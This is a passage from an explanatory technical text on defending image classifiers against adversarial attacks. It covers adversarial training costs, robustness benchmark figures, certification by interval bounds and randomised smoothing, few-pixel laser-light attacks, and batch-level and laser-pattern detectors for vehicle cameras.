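Consider one round of adversarial training on the three-input network from earlier. Its pixel $(0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ had a margin of 0.4 and a sum of absolute gradients of 7, so the label flipped at a budget of 0.0571. With a training budget of 0.03, the attack moves the pixel to $(0.57, 0.43, 0.23)$, where the margin is 0.19 and the loss is 0.603. One weight update on this loss, with a step size of 0.1, raises the margin of the *original* pixel to 0.451 and lowers the gradient sum to 6.99, so the label now flips at a budget of 0.0645.

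An ordinary update on the unaltered pixel would have reached 0.0636, so for one image the difference is small. Most of the gain comes from the wider margin, which ordinary training also produces. Over many updates, the sum of the gradients becomes more important. For a network that is linear within the budget, the loss after the worst perturbation is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon\|g\|_1)}\right)$$

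where $m$ is the margin and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. Training can lower this loss by widening the margin or by shrinking the gradients. It gains nothing against the attack from simply doubling all the logits, because that doubles both terms and the label flips at the same budget as before.

In adversarial training, each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training against a 20-step attack therefore takes about 21 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. Training against a one-step attack only doubles the computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way can fail against attacks with many steps. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was still difficult on ImageNet.

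### What it costs in accuracy, and how far it has come

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects figures on how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making networks resistant to attack. It covers 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests with AutoAttack, and compares each with a normally trained network of the same design, or of a similar design where Bunzel had no figure for the same one.

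| Images and budget | Networks | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

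These losses are estimates, because the normally trained networks had their own training recipes and Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the comparisons. If he counts only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 losses grow slightly. Two of the 186 networks did better than their normally trained counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features would predict some loss, since a network that ignores faint but useful patterns has less information to use.

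The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection, a very large WideResNet, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. An attacker who is allowed to change each value by up to about 3% can therefore get about one image in four misclassified. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had about 44% robust accuracy at the same budget. The best ImageNet figure is 62.12%, at the smaller budget of 4/255. Bunzel published the collection in July 2026, but its CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so a newer network may have done better.

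### What a certificate adds

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on a classifier's true resistance, because the attacks used to measure it can miss perturbations that would succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified gives a lower bound.

One way to get a certificate is to carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If each input of the three-input network can vary by up to $\epsilon$, the fish logit is at least $0.8 - 3\epsilon$ and the frog logit is at most $0.4 + 4\epsilon$. The label must stay "fish" as long as the difference between these bounds, $0.4 - 7\epsilon$, is positive, which holds when $\epsilon$ is below 0.0571. The attack first succeeds at this same budget, so no larger budget could be certified in this example.

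In larger networks the gap can be wide, because the ranges ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose one logit is $2u$ and the other is $u$, and $u$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The first logit is always larger, but its range is 0.6 to 1.4 and the second's is 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. The ranges tend to get looser with every layer.

Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. The program adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning label comes up with a probability of at least $p$, no perturbation shorter than

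$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified Euclidean length is 0.58.

That is far too short for points of light. The seven bright points in the earlier comparison have a length of 2.65. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, $p$ would be about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and a certificate for that length would need $\sigma \approx 0.70$. Noise that strong on a scale from 0 to 1 would obscure most of the photograph. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training for large perturbations of images like those in CIFAR-10.

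### Do these defences stop bright points of one colour?

A laser point falls outside the standard budgets. Raising one colour value from 0 to 1 is a change about 32 times the usual per-value limit of 8/255 and twice the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. Athalye and colleagues warned, citing earlier work, that training only against small changes to every value gives limited resistance under other measures. The few-pixel results given earlier support this. On nearly every image, changing 20 pixels defeated a network trained against small changes to every value. A network trained against a sparse attack still classified more than half of the images correctly.

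Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They prove that, for very wide two-layer networks, training with a small limit on the largest change favours classifiers with a low sum of absolute gradients, the same term as in the formula above. Penalising this sum tends to leave a few large gradients and many near zero, a pattern they also observed in trained networks.

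Concentrated gradients might help an attacker who can change only a few points, as an invented example shows. Suppose the absolute gradients of two ImageNet networks both add up to 10, but one network spreads them evenly over 150,528 input values and the other concentrates them in 100 values of 0.1 each. By the linear estimate, changing every input value by 4/255 shifts either network's margin by at most 0.16, while changing the 50 values with the largest gradients by 1 shifts the first margin by 0.003 and the second by 5. The estimate is unreliable for changes as large as 1, and Lunk and colleagues did not test few-pixel attacks, so this advantage remains a hypothesis.

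Adversarial training could use the laser itself as the opponent. With the camera response $c$ and the brightnesses $a_i$ from the earlier equation, the inner problem would be

$$\max_{a}\; L\left(\min(1,\, x + a c),\, y;\, \theta\right), \qquad 0 \le a_i \le A, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ above } 0$$

Training against few-pixel attacks is difficult because the strongest ones search for thousands of steps per image, too many to run in every round of training. A weaker attack would be faster, but the thermometer example shows what can happen to a network trained only against a weak attack.

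*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench against attacks limited by three measures of the change to an image: the largest change, the Euclidean length and the sum of absolute changes. It claims that this reveals failures that testing with only one measure would miss. The tests still do not include attacks limited by the number of pixels changed.

Some warning signs of a faulty attack also need adjusting for light of one colour. An attack without any limit should normally succeed on every image, but red light at any brightness failed to make the three-input network classify the fish as a frog. Failure at full power therefore does not prove that the attack is faulty. Raising the brightness limit must still never reduce success if the attacker can choose any brightness up to that limit. If the test fixes the brightness, success can fall at higher settings because pixels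 saturate. The comparison with randomly placed points needs no adjustment, and it is the easiest way to notice that the gradient has sent the search in the wrong direction.

### Detecting the attack instead

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images, rather than a single image, differs from a reference set of clean ones.

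Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the averages of the network's internal features and needed large batches. One such test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues look at the spread of the features instead. They first measure the average similarity between images in a set, which is lower when the spread is wider. They also add random noise to the images and compare how the features respond, because adversarial examples often lie close to a boundary between classes and react more strongly.

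To set the alarm threshold, the program mixes the reference images and the new ones, splits them at random many times and computes the combined measure for each split. It raises the alarm if the measure for the real split stands out from those for the random ones. The user decides how often a clean batch may cause a false alarm. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report better detection than earlier tests for budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255. With only ten images per batch and a budget of 4/255, they detected almost every attack. They also tested the detector on batches in which only 20% of the images were adversarial, and against an attacker who knew about it.

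Zhou and colleagues call a batch "sparsely" mixed when few of its images are adversarial, regardless of how many pixels were changed in each. The attacks they describe limit either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A perturbation made of a few bright points might be easier to detect because it looks so unusual, but these results don't show whether it is.

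The test has further problems when used on a camera. It reacts to any change in the images, so a change in the weather could set it off. Its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for independent images, but successive video frames are nearly identical. Even with independent frames, a camera that records 30 frames a second and tests them in batches of ten would raise a false alarm about every seven seconds at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An attacker who needs only one wrong label, as with the tench, may also never submit enough adversarial images to fill a batch.

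One defence built specifically for laser light analyses the camera image. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) summarises a study by Solanki and colleagues on lasers aimed at the cameras of self-driving vehicles. Their attacks use fixed patterns that need no adjustment from frame to frame. One is a bright streak, a static version of the laser beam that Duan and colleagues simulated, and another is a set of neon-green circles. Both made objects harder to recognise and disrupted how the vehicle combines camera images with distance measurements from lidar, its own laser scanner.

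Simple filters and colour checks caught the obvious patterns, while subtler ones required features that describe their shape. The combined detector reached more than 90% accuracy in real time on a compact computer. Vanderbilt University does not report a separate false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge whether the detector is usable. If it were right 90% of the time on both clean and attacked frames, and one frame in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

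The detector also only had to find fixed streaks or rings, whose recognisable shapes make them easier to detect than points placed by back-propagation. A white-box attacker can scatter a few small points and, if they know the detector, add its score to the loss to search for points that fool both the detector and the classifier. The university's summary mentions no test against an attacker who adapts in this way.
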